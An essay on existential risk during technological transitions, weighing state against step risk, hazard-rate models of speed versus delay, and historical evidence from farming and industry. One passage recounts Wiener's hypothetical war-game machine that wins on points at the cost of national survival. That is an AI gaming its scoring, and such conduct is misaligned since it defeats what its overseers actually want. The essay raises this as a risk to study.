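# The dangers of a transformative technology transition whose outcome is uncertain and unmeasured

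## Why a good destination does not make the transition safe

A transformative technology is one that changes society about as much as agriculture or industry did. The transition is the period between the first serious use of such a technology and a stable new order. A society can have good reasons to want that new order and still be ruined before reaching it.

There are few past transitions to learn from. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes history as a sequence of growth modes, each much faster than the one before, though he puts little weight on the inference that a still faster one may follow. Artificial intelligence is at present the main candidate for the next one. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to speed up research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. They expect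 this to bring far longer healthy lives, material abundance, and more competent government. They also list dangers people would have to get through to enjoy these benefits, including new weapons of mass destruction, seizures of power by whoever controls the strongest systems, and hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession.

The worst outcome of a transition is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord includes an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and an inescapable dystopia, but not a new dark age, however terrible, if people could one day recover from it. Much of the reasoning below also applies to lesser disasters, but its structure is clearest for permanent ones.

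### State risk, step risk and the hazard rate

State risks grow with the time spent in a given condition. Asteroids are the usual example, since without any effort to deflect them, a collision by 2030 is more likely than one by 2029. Other dangers come from moving to a new condition. Bostrom calls these step risks, and Ord calls them transition risks. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *State vs. step risk* traces the distinction to chapter 14 of Bostrom's book. It explains that a state risk gives people a reason to leave the dangerous condition soon, while a step risk gives no general reason to hurry or delay, because the total danger of the move doesn't usually depend on how long it takes. Fitch, interviewing Ord, went further and said that state risks should be met as fast as possible and transition risks managed as sustainably as possible. The definition alone doesn't support that advice,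 because it allows a slow transition to be as dangerous as a quick one.

The same entry infers that most existential risk comes from moving to new conditions, since most of it is man-made and man-made risks tend to be step risks. The correlation is loose, because one technology can bring both step risks and risks that accumulate over time. The first nuclear test was a step risk, but the danger from the arsenals that followed has built up year after year, like the danger from asteroids.

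We can quantify either kind using the hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Adding up the hazard rate over time gives the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). If the hazard rate is 1 percent a month for a year, H is 12 × 0.01 = 0.12, and the probability is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. This is slightly less than 12 percent because each month's risk applies only if the catastrophe has not already happened. Over ten years at the same rate, H is 1.2 and the probability is about 70 percent.

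A small annual risk can take centuries or millennia to become a near-certainty. *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies* (Baum, 2014) cites an analysis that puts the chance of nuclear war at 0.1 to 1 percent a year, and concludes that such a war is virtually certain over hundreds or thousands of years. At 1 percent a year, the chance passes 95 percent after three centuries. At 0.1 percent, it reaches only about 26 percent in that time and takes three thousand years to reach 95 percent. Both calculations assume that nobody lowers the annual risk in the meantime.

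### Where the idea comes from

This worry predates the terms now used for it. In 1955 *Fortune* ran a series of mostly optimistic forecasts about America in 1980, and as The Free Press recounts, the mathematician John von Neumann's was the exception. Von Neumann (1955), in *Can we survive technology?*, argued that the industrial revolution had been able to continue from the mid-eighteenth to the early twentieth century because of a safety factor, room to expand, which was now running out. Human reaction times and habits hardly change, so people mostly used faster machines to do things on a larger scale in the same time, rather than the same things in less time. States, firms and armies grew to match. As long as there was more territory to draw in, this growth absorbed the tensions that technology created. By the middle of the twentieth century, the units affected were approaching the size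 of the earth, which left no room for further expansion.

He did not blame any particular invention. The techniques that create the danger are useful or closely related to useful ones, and the more useful they are, the more they can destabilise. The only remedy he offered was "a long sequence of small, correct decisions".

Von Neumann also warned that most first guesses about the effects of new technology turn out wrong, and his own guesses bear this out. He thought that within a few decades energy might be free and deliberate intervention in the climate would probably begin. Seventy years later, neither has happened. Yet in the same essay he noted that carbon dioxide from coal and oil might already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit.

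Five years after von Neumann's essay, Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, added the problem of learning too late what a machine is doing. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) discussed programs that learned to play checkers and could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. He granted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but they may not do so until it has finished its task, when criticism no longer helps. He compared this to locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which patients with sound muscles fall over because they cannot sense their posture. Similarly, an operator may have a working off switch and not learn until too late that it was time to use it.

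Wiener's hardest case was a learning machine in charge of launching a nuclear war. Nobody could train it on real nuclear wars, because enough of them to learn from would probably have wiped humanity out. It would have to learn from war games, and if the scoring rules differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival. Wiener also argued that valuing knowledge does not justify assuming that the faster people use new powers, the better.

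The astronomer Carl Sagan gave the period its best-known name, "technological adolescence". In *The Quest for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, written in the late 1970s, he pointed out that humans know about the evolution of only one civilisation, their own, and cannot see its future. A single radio message from another world would therefore be very valuable even before anyone decoded it, because whoever sent it must have lived through the dangerous period. It would prove that survival is possible, but not how often civilisations survive, since the ones that failed send nothing. The adolescence metaphor is also more optimistic than the evidence supports. People know that most adolescents grow up because they have watched many of them do it, but they have never observed a second civilisation.

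Ord reprints a passage from Sagan's *Pale Blue Dot* (1994) in his book, and he summarizes the predicament much as Sagan does. In Ord's account, humanity has gained the power to destroy itself without the wisdom to make sure that it does not.

### The argument in steps

Put together, these ideas make an argument with five premises.

1. The value of the destination counts only if people reach it.
2. The chance of reaching it depends on the route.
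3. Nobody has travelled a comparable route.
4. Nobody is measuring the outcomes that matter.
5. Some errors are permanent.

The first premise distinguishes the value of the destination, V, from the chance of reaching it, p, which are easy to confuse. If F is the value of what remains after a failure, the expected value of setting out is pV + (1 − p)F, and raising V does not change p.

An enthusiast can answer that a large enough value of success, V, makes up for a low probability of success, p. Baum gives the example of a technology with a 50 percent chance of killing everyone and a 50 percent chance of doubling the human population at no loss in quality of life. The expected population is the same with the technology as without it. He also considers a success that multiplies the population a thousandfold. By the same calculation, launching would then raise the expected population if the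 chance of success were even slightly above one in a thousand. Baum leaves open whether anyone should reason this way. But even someone who does has reason to care about the route, because each added point of safety is worth more when the destination is more valuable. In the thousandfold case, raising the chance of success from one in a thousand to one in two multiplies the expected population by five hundred.

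If the benefits arrived in full along the way, we would lose much less from a failure at the end. A technology may cure diseases for years before anything goes wrong, and those years matter to the people who live them, but they are a small part of what an existential catastrophe would take away.

People can make a transition safer by changing how it is carried out only if its chance of going well depends on that. Otherwise, they can only choose whether to go ahead. The Trinity test of 1945, the first detonation of a nuclear weapon, came close to this second case. Some of the physicists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The laws of physics either allowed that or did not, so only better calculation beforehand could have helped, not a gentler way of setting off the bomb. By contrast, when a transition runs for years through the decisions of many firms and governments, those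 decisions can affect how it turns out. Von Neumann's advice about small correct decisions makes sense only if they do.

When a transition has no close precedent, planners lose their usual first guide, the record of comparable ones. Such a record would show how often transitions ended badly and which habits the survivors shared. The histories of agriculture and industry provide some evidence, but by von Neumann's account, people passed the earlier tests while they still had room to expand, and that room is gone. This difference weakens the natural objection, von Neumann's own hopeful remark that the human species has faced similar tests before and come through after varying amounts of trouble.

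People ordinarily rely on measurement as well as precedent to guide them. With good measurements of the outcomes that matter, a lack of precedent would be much less frightening, because a society could proceed in small steps, watch the results, and slow down when it saw trouble. The lack of measurement is also the most open to change of the five premises. It reflects what people have so far managed or bothered to measure, and they can start measuring other things.

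Ignorance is dangerous because of the last premise, that some errors cannot be repaired. Societies have taken up most technologies by making errors and learning from them. If every error could be repaired, a society could go through this transition the same way, without knowing the route or measuring its progress, though with some waste and grief. But existential risks, Ord writes in *The Precipice*, call for foresight rather than trial and error, because they allow no second chances. Since at least some errors cannot be repaired, keeping the ability to change course has a value of its own.

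Someone can accept all five premises and still expect a safe transition, because none of them establishes how large the danger is. The premises show that a transition is not necessarily safe enough just because it leads to a good world, but they do not show that anyone should stop or even slow down.

### Uncertain, unprecedented, unmeasured

Three of the conditions in this argument often occur together, and people use the words for them loosely. A transition is uncertain if nobody can predict how it will go, unprecedented if there is no record of anything like it, and unmeasured if nobody can tell how it is going.

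A situation can be uncertain, unprecedented or unmeasured without being the other two. Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers is only uncertain, because the odds are familiar and the result is immediately clear. The first probe to a planet is unprecedented, but mechanics predicts its path closely and radio signals show whether it is on course. Wiener imagined an unmeasured case, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. Making bottles is an old trade, and anyone could have predicted that endless production would outrun demand. The owner goes bankrupt because he doesn't learn how many bottles are unsold until six months after he should have stopped.

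All three conditions held for the radio message that astronomers sent from the Arecibo telescope in 1974 towards stars some 25,000 light years away. Nobody could predict how another civilisation might respond, there was no earlier contact to consult, and Baum calculated in 2014 that no reply could reach the earth for another 49,960 years.

Uncertainty and lack of measurement need different remedies. Spreading one's bets helps with uncertainty, but it would not have helped the factory owner, who needed a weekly count of his stock. Better instruments would not have told the physicists at Trinity in advance what they most wanted to know, because the first reading would have come from the explosion itself.

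### The price of refusing

Baum argues that avoiding a risky transition can also leave people worse off. He defines the great downside dilemma as a choice about whether to take a risk that would greatly improve the human condition if it turned out well, but would cause a catastrophe that could destroy civilisation if it turned out badly. Refusing the risk means going without the improvement, and sometimes remaining in desperate circumstances.

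The American government believed that refusing to go ahead with the Trinity test would mean a long and bloody invasion of Japan. The physicists thought the test was exceedingly unlikely to ignite the atmosphere, and it went ahead even though their report ended by calling further work on the subject "highly desirable".

Baum's example from climate policy is a case where refusing a technology may be right. Particles injected into the stratosphere would block some sunlight and cool the earth, but they fall out within about five or ten years and have to be replaced. If a war or a pandemic stopped the injections, temperatures would rise rapidly while people were already struggling with that catastrophe. The injections would therefore create a new state risk that lasts as long as the warming they mask, perhaps for centuries. Baum thought it quite plausible that civilisation could endure the worst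 of ordinary global warming but not such a rebound. In that case, he concluded, people should forgo the injections and endure the warming.

He asked whether anyone should launch artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine capable across many domains as humans are, if building it carries a 50 percent chance of killing everyone but without it humanity has a 60 percent chance of dying out from something else. The figures are illustrative, and they leave out a difference in timing. Launching takes on the whole 50 percent at once. The 60 percent, if it comes from ordinary state risks, accumulates over about 92 years at a hazard rate of 1 percent a year. In that time people could lower the rate or find a safer way to build the machine. The comparison favours launching only if they would do neither.

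Refusing a technology may also be harder than the dilemma implies. Von Neumann called the banning of particular technologies a "pseudosolution". He argued that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together to separate for long, and that whoever breaks the ban gains a military advantage from the harmful ones. Enforcement would have to be worldwide, and an authority able to manage that would mean that nations had already settled their quarrels. Baum saw a related difficulty with AI. It requires powerful computers but no exotic materials, so making certain that it was given up might mean giving up much of computing. These are good arguments against permanent prohibition but weaker arguments against delay. Von Neumann himself allowed that military secrecy, which in his experience lasted perhaps half a decade, could be worth having for the few years it gained.

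Baum suggested making the gamble less tempting. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions reduces both the harm from ordinary warming and the size of the rebound if geoengineering fails. Better conditions for the world's poor and fewer countries on the brink of war would leave fewer people like the sick and penniless man in his opening example, who might accept a one-in-six chance of being shot to get a million dollars.

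## The danger of changing and the danger of standing still

Whether a faster transition would be safer depends on how much of its danger is state risk, which builds up with time, and how much is step risk, which comes with each move into a new condition.

Nuclear weapons show why this sorting needs care. The danger of the Trinity test was over within moments, but the test led to a lasting danger, because nuclear war between superpowers has been possible since the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. At the 0.1 to 1 percent a year that Baum cites, the chance of such a war over those 77 years would be 7 to 54 percent. The fact that none has happened is some evidence against the higher annual estimates and almost none against the lower ones. A nuclear war would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe. Still, judging the bomb in 1945 only by the danger of the first explosion would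 have left out nearly all the danger it brought.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) similarly separates two dangers of AI. The first comes from having a model of a given capability in use, and it accumulates each month. The second comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. A company that stops training stronger models avoids the second danger for as long as the pause lasts, but the models already in use remain as dangerous as before.

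### When the danger depends on the level of technology

The most developed argument that speed makes people safer is in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), by Trammell, an economist, and Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. They begin with pure state risk, where the hazard rate, h, is assumed to depend only on the overall level of technology, A. This level includes protections as well as threats, so a society able to engineer pathogens may also be able to detect new diseases early and make vaccines. They also assume that technology keeps advancing and passes each level once.

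The cumulative hazard is then H = ∫ h(A) dt. If technology advances at speed v, it takes a time of dA/v to cross a small stretch dA. Substituting this gives

H = ∫ (h(A) / v) dA.

The sum now runs over levels of technology instead of years, and speed appears only in the denominator. A society that moves through a range of technology levels twice as fast therefore takes on half the risk in that range.

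Suppose a society will pass through three stages, each lasting fifty years at the present pace, with hazard rates of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1 percent a year, and that the danger afterwards is negligible. The cumulative hazard H is 0.05 + 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.3, and the chance of survival is 74 percent. At double speed each stage lasts 25 years, so H falls to 0.15 and the chance of survival rises to 86 percent. Yet people living through the faster version would see the hazard rate quadruple after 25 years instead of 50, and they might well conclude that the speed had put them in more danger.

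If technology stops advancing for good, the hazard rate stays constant. However small that rate is, H grows without limit and the chance of survival falls towards zero. Returning to a safer level of technology doesn't help either if people then repeat the same development. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The hazard rate may have been much lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and with enough repetitions one would presumably end in catastrophe.

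The argument for speed works only if H is finite, which requires the hazard rate to fall towards zero fast enough as technology advances. If the rate doesn't fall fast enough, catastrophe is certain, and a temporary acceleration cannot change that. A permanent acceleration sometimes can, because it may make H finite.

### Why the danger might fall

Nothing so far explains why more advanced technology should be safer, and the record since 1945 suggests the opposite. To supply a reason, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a planner who can give up consumption for safety. If x is the share of possible consumption that people actually enjoy, consumption is C = A·x and the hazard rate is

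h = c · A^α · x^β,

where c is a constant and α and β are positive. At any fixed x, then, better technology always means more danger. The planner can offset this by lowering x, for example by banning risky production methods or paying for early detection of pandemics.

While people are poor, extra consumption is worth a great deal to them and the future they stand to lose is worth comparatively little, so the planner sacrifices no consumption for safety and the hazard rate climbs. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less and they have more to lose, so the planner gives up a growing share of consumption and the hazard rate eventually falls. The two authors call this rise and fall an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the similar curve economists have proposed for pollution and income.

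Whether it falls fast enough depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people grow richer. When γ is 1, a one percent gain in consumption is worth the same to rich and poor people, and when γ is above 1, it is worth less to the rich. In this model, people have a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is above 1, as a good deal of economic evidence suggests it is.

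Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate this with γ at 1.5 and growth of 2 percent a year, starting in 1949. They set today's hazard rate at 0.1 percent a year and let it start falling about 25 years from now. The chance of surviving from today on is then about 65 percent. They then suppose that technology leaps today to the level it would otherwise have reached in ten years. The leap skips a decade in which the hazard rate would have started at 0.1 percent a year and grown by 2 percent a year, which removes about 0.011 from H. This raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points, a relative increase of about 1.1 percent.

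The 65 percent is an illustration rather than a forecast, because the two authors took today's hazard rate from a much-cited figure in Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of the economics of climate change and chose the timing of the peak partly to make a clear picture. The size of the gain is more informative. By the same arithmetic, freezing technology for ten years and then carrying on as before would lower the chance of survival by about 0.6 percentage points. So even where the model favours speed, a temporary pause is a small mistake, although a permanent one would be fatal.

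In the model, most of the danger also lies far in the future. With the simulation's values, the hazard rate eventually declines by only about 0.4 percent a year, so it takes some 170 years to halve. More than nine tenths of the cumulative hazard comes after the peak. Growth and safety spending over the next few centuries therefore matter much more in this model than gaining or losing a decade now.

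### When the danger lies in the move

For step risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner gave two examples in a talk in January 2025: a frontier virology laboratory, and the building of an AI whose effects are immediate but unknown beforehand. To describe such cases, they let the hazard rate depend on the speed of progress, raised to an exponent, ζ (zeta). Leaving policy aside, the hazard rate is c · A^α · v^ζ. Dividing by v as before, to add up over levels of technology instead of years, gives

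H = ∫ c · A^α · v^(ζ−1) dA.

Going faster raises the danger per year but shortens the time, and the exponent settles which effect is larger. These are the results of doubling the speed across a given stretch:

| Exponent ζ | Hazard rate per year | Total hazard over the stretch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (pure state risk) | unchanged | halved |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as high | 0.7 times as high |
| 1 | doubled | unchanged |
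| 2 | 4 times as high | doubled |

The exponent is 1 if the risk of each experiment doesn't depend on how many others are running. It is above 1 if experiments are more dangerous when run at the same time than one after another, perhaps because people start the next one before they have learned from the last. It is below 1 if running them at the same time is less dangerous, perhaps because one team can monitor several at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner do not estimate the exponent for any real technology, and it would probably differ between, say, virology and AI.

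*Life and Growth* (2013), by the economist Charles Jones, presents a "Russian roulette" model in which each generation decides whether to do research. Research usually raises consumption, but with a small probability, π, it causes a disaster that kills that generation. If a generation does no research, its consumption stays the same and it runs no risk.

Playing Russian roulette more slowly doesn't make each pull less dangerous. With one bullet in six chambers and a fresh spin every time, a player has a 40 percent chance of surviving five pulls, whether they take an hour or a decade. Someone who stops after two has a 69 percent chance. Similarly, if each new discovery carries a risk, speeding up or slowing down research that people will do anyway leaves the total danger unchanged, while stopping it for good avoids the risk of all later discoveries. This is why Trammell and Aschenbrenner find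 that a complete stop is the safest course when all the risk comes from such steps, even in cases where faster progress is safer than slower progress.

Jones's model also says when people should stop. Research is worth its risk if

growth from a discovery > (π / (1 − π)) × (value of a year of life / a year's consumption).

A later paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), puts the last ratio at about 6 for the United States today. A discovery that raises consumption by 2 percent is therefore worth a risk of up to about 1 in 300. Once people are rich enough for the ratio to reach 12, they should accept only half that risk. If γ is 1 or more, the ratio keeps rising, so they eventually stop doing research altogether.

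*The A.I. Dilemma* applies similar reasoning to human extinction. Jones supposes that each year of using AI raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent risk of extinction. He treats all the growth and all the risk as arriving at once, so people choose only how many years' worth to take. If γ is 1, they should take 40 years' worth, which would make them 55 times richer but carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the risk is 2 percent instead of 1, they should not use the AI at all. If the risk is 1 percent but γ is 2, they should stop after 4.5 years, with a 4 percent chance of extinction. Jones says that he made up the two risk figures, but nobody has measurements good enough to tell 1 percent from 2, and when γ is 1 that difference determines whether people should use the AI at all. He finds that even when γ is 2 or more, people may reasonably bear much larger risks if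 AI also lowers ordinary mortality, since longer life doesn't lose its value in the way extra consumption does.

### Bostrom's urn

In Jones's model, people know the odds before they take the risk. Bostrom drops this assumption in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). According to a forum *Book Review* of Aschenbrenner's work, Bostrom compares technological development to pulling balls out of an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones are mixed, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have not drawn a black ball so far, but they can't see the colour of the next ball or put any ball back.

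Bostrom illustrates this with nuclear weapons. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which few organisations can produce, and this has kept the number of nuclear powers small. Nobody knew about this obstacle before working out the physics. If a bomb had needed only materials that anyone could buy, cities might not have survived the discovery for long. On this view, civilisation survived the twentieth century partly by luck, and the fact that it has drawn only white and grey balls so far is little evidence of what remains in the urn.

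Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat each draw as a step, so their exponent ζ describes whether drawing several balls at once is more dangerous than drawing them one by one, and α describes whether later balls tend to be worse. But because nobody can put a ball back, a draw can also begin a lasting state risk, as drawing the atomic bomb did. A black ball destroys civilisation only by default, and Bostrom allows that a world with much stronger policing and international government might survive one. If people can build such institutions between draws, drawing more slowly helps even though the balls in the urn stay the same. But an institution able to police every workshop in the world would be dangerous in the wrong hands.

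### Both dangers at once

Most transitions involve both kinds of risk, and then neither full speed nor a standstill need be safest. Suppose that progress at today's pace carries a state risk of 0.1 percent a year and a step risk of 0.4 percent a year, and that the exponent for the step risk is 2. Over the amount of progress that now takes a year, the total hazard at v times today's pace is

0.1/v + 0.4·v percent.

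At today's pace this comes to 0.5 percent. At half the pace it is 0.4 percent, the lowest possible. At a quarter of the pace it is 0.5 percent again, because the extra years of state risk cancel the gain from slowing down. The best speed would be zero only if there were no state risk.

The main result of the revised *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) is that the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero and "may easily be high". At lower rates, people give up consumption without becoming any safer. This matters to anyone who assumes that delay has no downside. But the safest rate may still be far below the current one, as it is in the example, and the general result does not show whether a society is growing faster or slower than the safest rate.

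Smaller accidents offer a partial check on whether a risk comes from remaining in the current state or from introducing new technology. If accidents continue at a steady rate while nobody introduces anything new, the risk comes from the current state, and waiting adds to it. If they cluster around the first uses of each new technology and then die away, the risk comes from introducing it, and hurrying gains nothing. The check may fail for the worst disasters, which can have different causes from the accidents people survive.

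### What the case for speed assumes

The argument that speed reduces state risk requires every technology that affects the danger to speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which this fails. The hazard rate is A/(1 + t)², where A is the level of technology and t is time. Technology raises the hazard, while protections improve over time at a rate that doesn't depend on technology. Suppose A grows as (1 + t)^k. If k is below 1, the cumulative hazard H is finite and people have some chance of surviving. If an acceleration raises k above 1, H becomes infinite and the chance of survival falls to zero.

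With k at 0.5, for instance, H is 2 and the chance of survival is 14 percent. With k at 1.5, the hazard rate still falls, but too slowly for anyone to survive. With k at 0, technology stands still, H is 1, and the chance of survival is 37 percent, the best of the three. Both of the earlier conclusions are reversed, even though all the risk here is state risk. Fast enough technological change makes catastrophe certain, while permanent stagnation leaves a chance of survival because the protections keep improving even when technology doesn't.

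Whether speed makes us safer depends on where the protections come from. Speeding up everything also brings forward protections that arrive with general progress, such as vaccines and detectors. But if the protections are treaties, or habits of caution that people acquire over a generation, faster laboratories bring forward only the danger. *Faster, please!*, a newsletter that favours technological progress, cites nuclear weapons in support of speed, because early ones had fewer safety controls than today's. But those controls could equally have come from decades of practice and negotiation, which would support going slowly. Actual decisions also usually concern one technology, and speeding up AI does not speed up everything that bears on safety by the same amount. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves note that helping vaccine research while discouraging the engineering of pathogens may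 well reduce the risk of pandemics more than any change in the general pace.

Their model also assumes that a planner sets safety spending and always chooses the best policy. The planner need not care much about the distant future, but must weigh costs and benefits correctly for everyone. Real governments compete, and they can leave others to pay for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that the actual response to existential risk is far from optimal even for people who discount the future at ordinary rates. If so, growing richer may not bring the sacrifices that the Kuznets curve depends on. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could reverse their result, but think the failure would have to be severe and lasting.

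Good policy also matters for step risk. When faster progress makes each year more dangerous, the planner spends more on safety that year, so acceleration can reduce the total risk even when the exponent is above 1. Once the planner starts making sacrifices, the exponent at which speed becomes harmful rises from 1 to 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 with the simulation's values. Until then it stays at 1, and in the simulation the sacrifices begin only about 25 years from now. The higher threshold also depends on protections that cover many experiments without extra spending on each, such as monitoring wastewater for new diseases. Protective equipment that every laboratory has to buy doesn't qualify. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that this part of their work is not a thorough study of step risk.

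Popular accounts have dropped most of these conditions. *Faster, please!*, in *AI acceleration*, argues that if safe AI takes ten steps, people who take them in five years instead of twenty are exposed to less risk. That is true only if the danger lies in the time between steps rather than in the steps themselves. The business newsletter 2PM, in *Strategy* (2026), moves from the finding that permanent stagnation is fatal to the claim that a pause "merely increases exposure time". A pause does increase exposure time, but the increase must be weighed against whatever people do with that time. Neither conclusion follows from the paper, which states that it is not an argument against regulation. In its model, progress makes people safer largely because it brings severe regulation sooner.

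### Whether the time of perils will end

Sagan's hope that a civilisation can grow out of its dangerous period is now known as the "time of perils" hypothesis. The case for speed depends on it, and so does the value of reducing risk now. If the hazard rate stays at 0.1 percent a year for ever, humanity can expect to last about another thousand years, and removing every risk for the next century would add only a hundred years. If the rate will soon fall almost to zero, surviving the next century could give humanity millions of years.

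The philosopher David Thorstad objects that people who rely on the hypothesis have mostly asserted it. According to a forum *Summary* of his *High risk, low reward*, he considers the Kuznets curve the best argument for it but finds a gap in the version he examined, an earlier one by Aschenbrenner alone. In that version, consumption drives the risk, so a society can make itself safer by consuming less. Thorstad replies that technology plausibly drives the risks that worry people most, and if so, the model gives no strong reason to expect them to fall.

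Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that their later model survives this criticism, since its hazard rate does rise with technology. This answers the objection as Thorstad put it, but the planner still gives up consumption for safety, and they have to assume that this works well enough. β must be larger than α, which means that people could lower the hazard rate by holding their consumption constant and putting every further gain into safety. Otherwise, Trammell and Aschenbrenner write, catastrophe would be unavoidable unless consumption fell to zero. Whether the condition holds for a pathogen that a small group could make depends on biology and policing, and can't be determined from a growth model.

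There is some evidence that societies start to pay for this kind of safety as they grow richer. Three hundred years ago hardly anyone had the idea that humanity might destroy itself, so nobody spent anything on preventing it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Ord's estimate that by 2020 people were spending about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk. They think the real effort is much larger, because the estimate leaves out the cost of regulation and of precautions that people take mainly against smaller disasters. Spending has moved in the direction the Kuznets curve requires, but the danger has risen too, and the curve will hold only if spending overtakes it.

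If the time of perils never ends, the speed of technological development can change when a catastrophe comes but not whether it comes. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that acceleration may then shorten the life of a civilisation that could have lasted a long time at a lower, less dangerous level of technology.

Even if the dangerous period does end, it matters how high the risk rises. A commenter in the forum thread *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suspected that the case for speeding through breaks down when the peak is high enough. Suppose that the hazard rate is 0.1 percent a year today, and that the transition would raise it to 5 percent for a century before bringing lasting safety. People would then have a 0.7 percent chance of surviving the transition at the normal pace. If they got through it in 25 years, the chance would be 29 percent, so the commenter is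 wrong about people who will make the transition anyway. If they stayed at today's hazard rate, they would have a 37 percent chance of lasting a thousand years, a 5 percent chance of lasting three thousand, and no chance of lasting forever. Someone who cares only about the permanent future should therefore favor making the transition as fast as possible, but giving real weight to the next thousand years is a reason to wait, at least until people find a safer way through.

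## Estimating a danger that has no precedent

The calculations so far used made-up or borrowed hazard rates. Anyone deciding about a real transition needs an estimate of its danger, or at least a defensible range, but there is no record of similar transitions to base one on. The closest precedents are the two great transitions people have completed, to farming and to industry.

### What farming and industry cost

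Hunger and disease in childhood stunt growth, mark the teeth and leave lesions on the bones, so archaeologists can compare the health of people who lived before and after a region took up farming. *Paleopathology at the Origins of Agriculture* (1984), edited by Mark Cohen and George Armelagos, collected such comparisons from around the world and found that health got worse in 19 of 21 societies. *Stature and robusticity during the agricultural transition* (Mummert, Esche, Robinson and Armelagos, 2011) reviewed the studies published since then, most of which found that adults became shorter as people relied more on crops. Likely causes include diets built on a single crop, seasonal hunger, and infections that spread more easily in crowded settlements.

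Early farmers might have been shorter because they were migrants with genes for a smaller build. To test this, Marciniak and colleagues (2022) studied 167 ancient Europeans for whom they had both bones and DNA. They predicted each person's height from the DNA and compared it with the height of the skeleton. After accounting for these predictions, early farmers were about 3.8 centimetres shorter than earlier hunter-gatherers. The gap narrowed when the researchers allowed more fully for ancestry, so its size is uncertain. It closed gradually over thousands of years, through the Copper, Bronze and Iron Ages.

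Wood, Milner, Harpending and Weiss raised a harder objection in *The Osteological Paradox* (1992). Lesions take time to form, so they appear only on the bones of people who lived with an illness for a while, not those it killed quickly. More lesions in a cemetery could therefore mean that people had become better at surviving disease. The objection weakens the evidence from lesions more than the evidence from height, though average height would also fall if more sickly children survived to adulthood.

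Industrialization left written records. *Engels' Pause* (2009), by the economic historian Robert Allen, combines estimates of British national output with Charles Feinstein's index of real wages. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46 percent and real wages by only 12 percent. From 1840 to 1900, real wages grew faster, rising by 123 percent while output per worker rose by 90 percent. Wages had lagged behind output for about sixty years, longer than most workers of the time lived.

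Gregory Clark, using the wages of building workers and his own price index, found that workers gained considerably more in this period. Allen traced most of the disagreement to the price index and, after revising it, came out close to Feinstein. Records of height have not settled the question. Floud, Wachter and Gregory (1990), who used the records of military recruits, found that British men grew taller until those born around the 1820s and then shorter until the middle of the century. John Komlos dated the start of the decline to the middle of the eighteenth century. Armies turned short men away, so both sides had to estimate how many were missing. Bodenhorn, Guinnane and Mroz (2017) doubt that there was a decline at all, because tall and healthy men stop enlisting when civilian jobs improve, which lowers the average height of recruits even if men in general aren't getting shorter.

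Even with these doubts, farming and industry show that the transition to a richer world can harm the people living through it for generations, and that the harm can be hard to measure until long afterwards. Nobody in 1830 had figures for national output or average wages, and historians were still arguing about them more than 150 years later. But the harm that farming and industry did is no guide to how often a technology capable of killing everyone would do so, because nobody has described a plausible way in which farming or the early factories could have. Farming spread over thousands of years among scattered populations, so a failed harvest or an epidemic in one valley did not affect the others.

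### How little survival proves

Someone might answer that people have come through every transition so far. Suppose we count three comparable ones, adding nuclear weapons to farming and industry, although the danger from nuclear weapons has not ended. If each transition carried the same independent risk p, the chance of surviving all three was (1 − p)³. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3) ≈ 0.63.

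At 95 percent confidence, surviving three transitions rules out only risks above 63 percent per transition. It is not evidence that the risk was that high, since a risk of zero fits the record better. Getting the upper limit below 10 percent would take 29 survivals, and getting it below 1 percent would take 299.

Another common method starts by treating every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then updates on the record. After three survivals, the estimated risk from the next transition is 1 in 5. Most of that figure comes from the starting assumption, which alone implies a risk of 1 in 2.

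We can learn much more about a danger from a long record, but new technologies don't have one. For natural hazards, the record is about 200,000 years of human existence. If asteroids, volcanoes and other natural hazards had carried a 1 in 14,000 chance of extinction each year, humans would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of surviving this long. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) cite this annual figure as an upper bound on natural extinction risk, but caution that it assumes people in the Stone Age were as vulnerable as people are today.

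Past survival is also weaker evidence of safety than the arithmetic implies, because only civilisations that survived can count their past survivals. If a thousand planets each went through three transitions with a 50 percent risk of extinction each time, about 125 would survive. Historians on those 125 planets would find a perfect record, and so would historians on planets where the transitions carried no risk. They couldn't tell from the record alone which kind of planet they lived on. This distortion is called observer selection.

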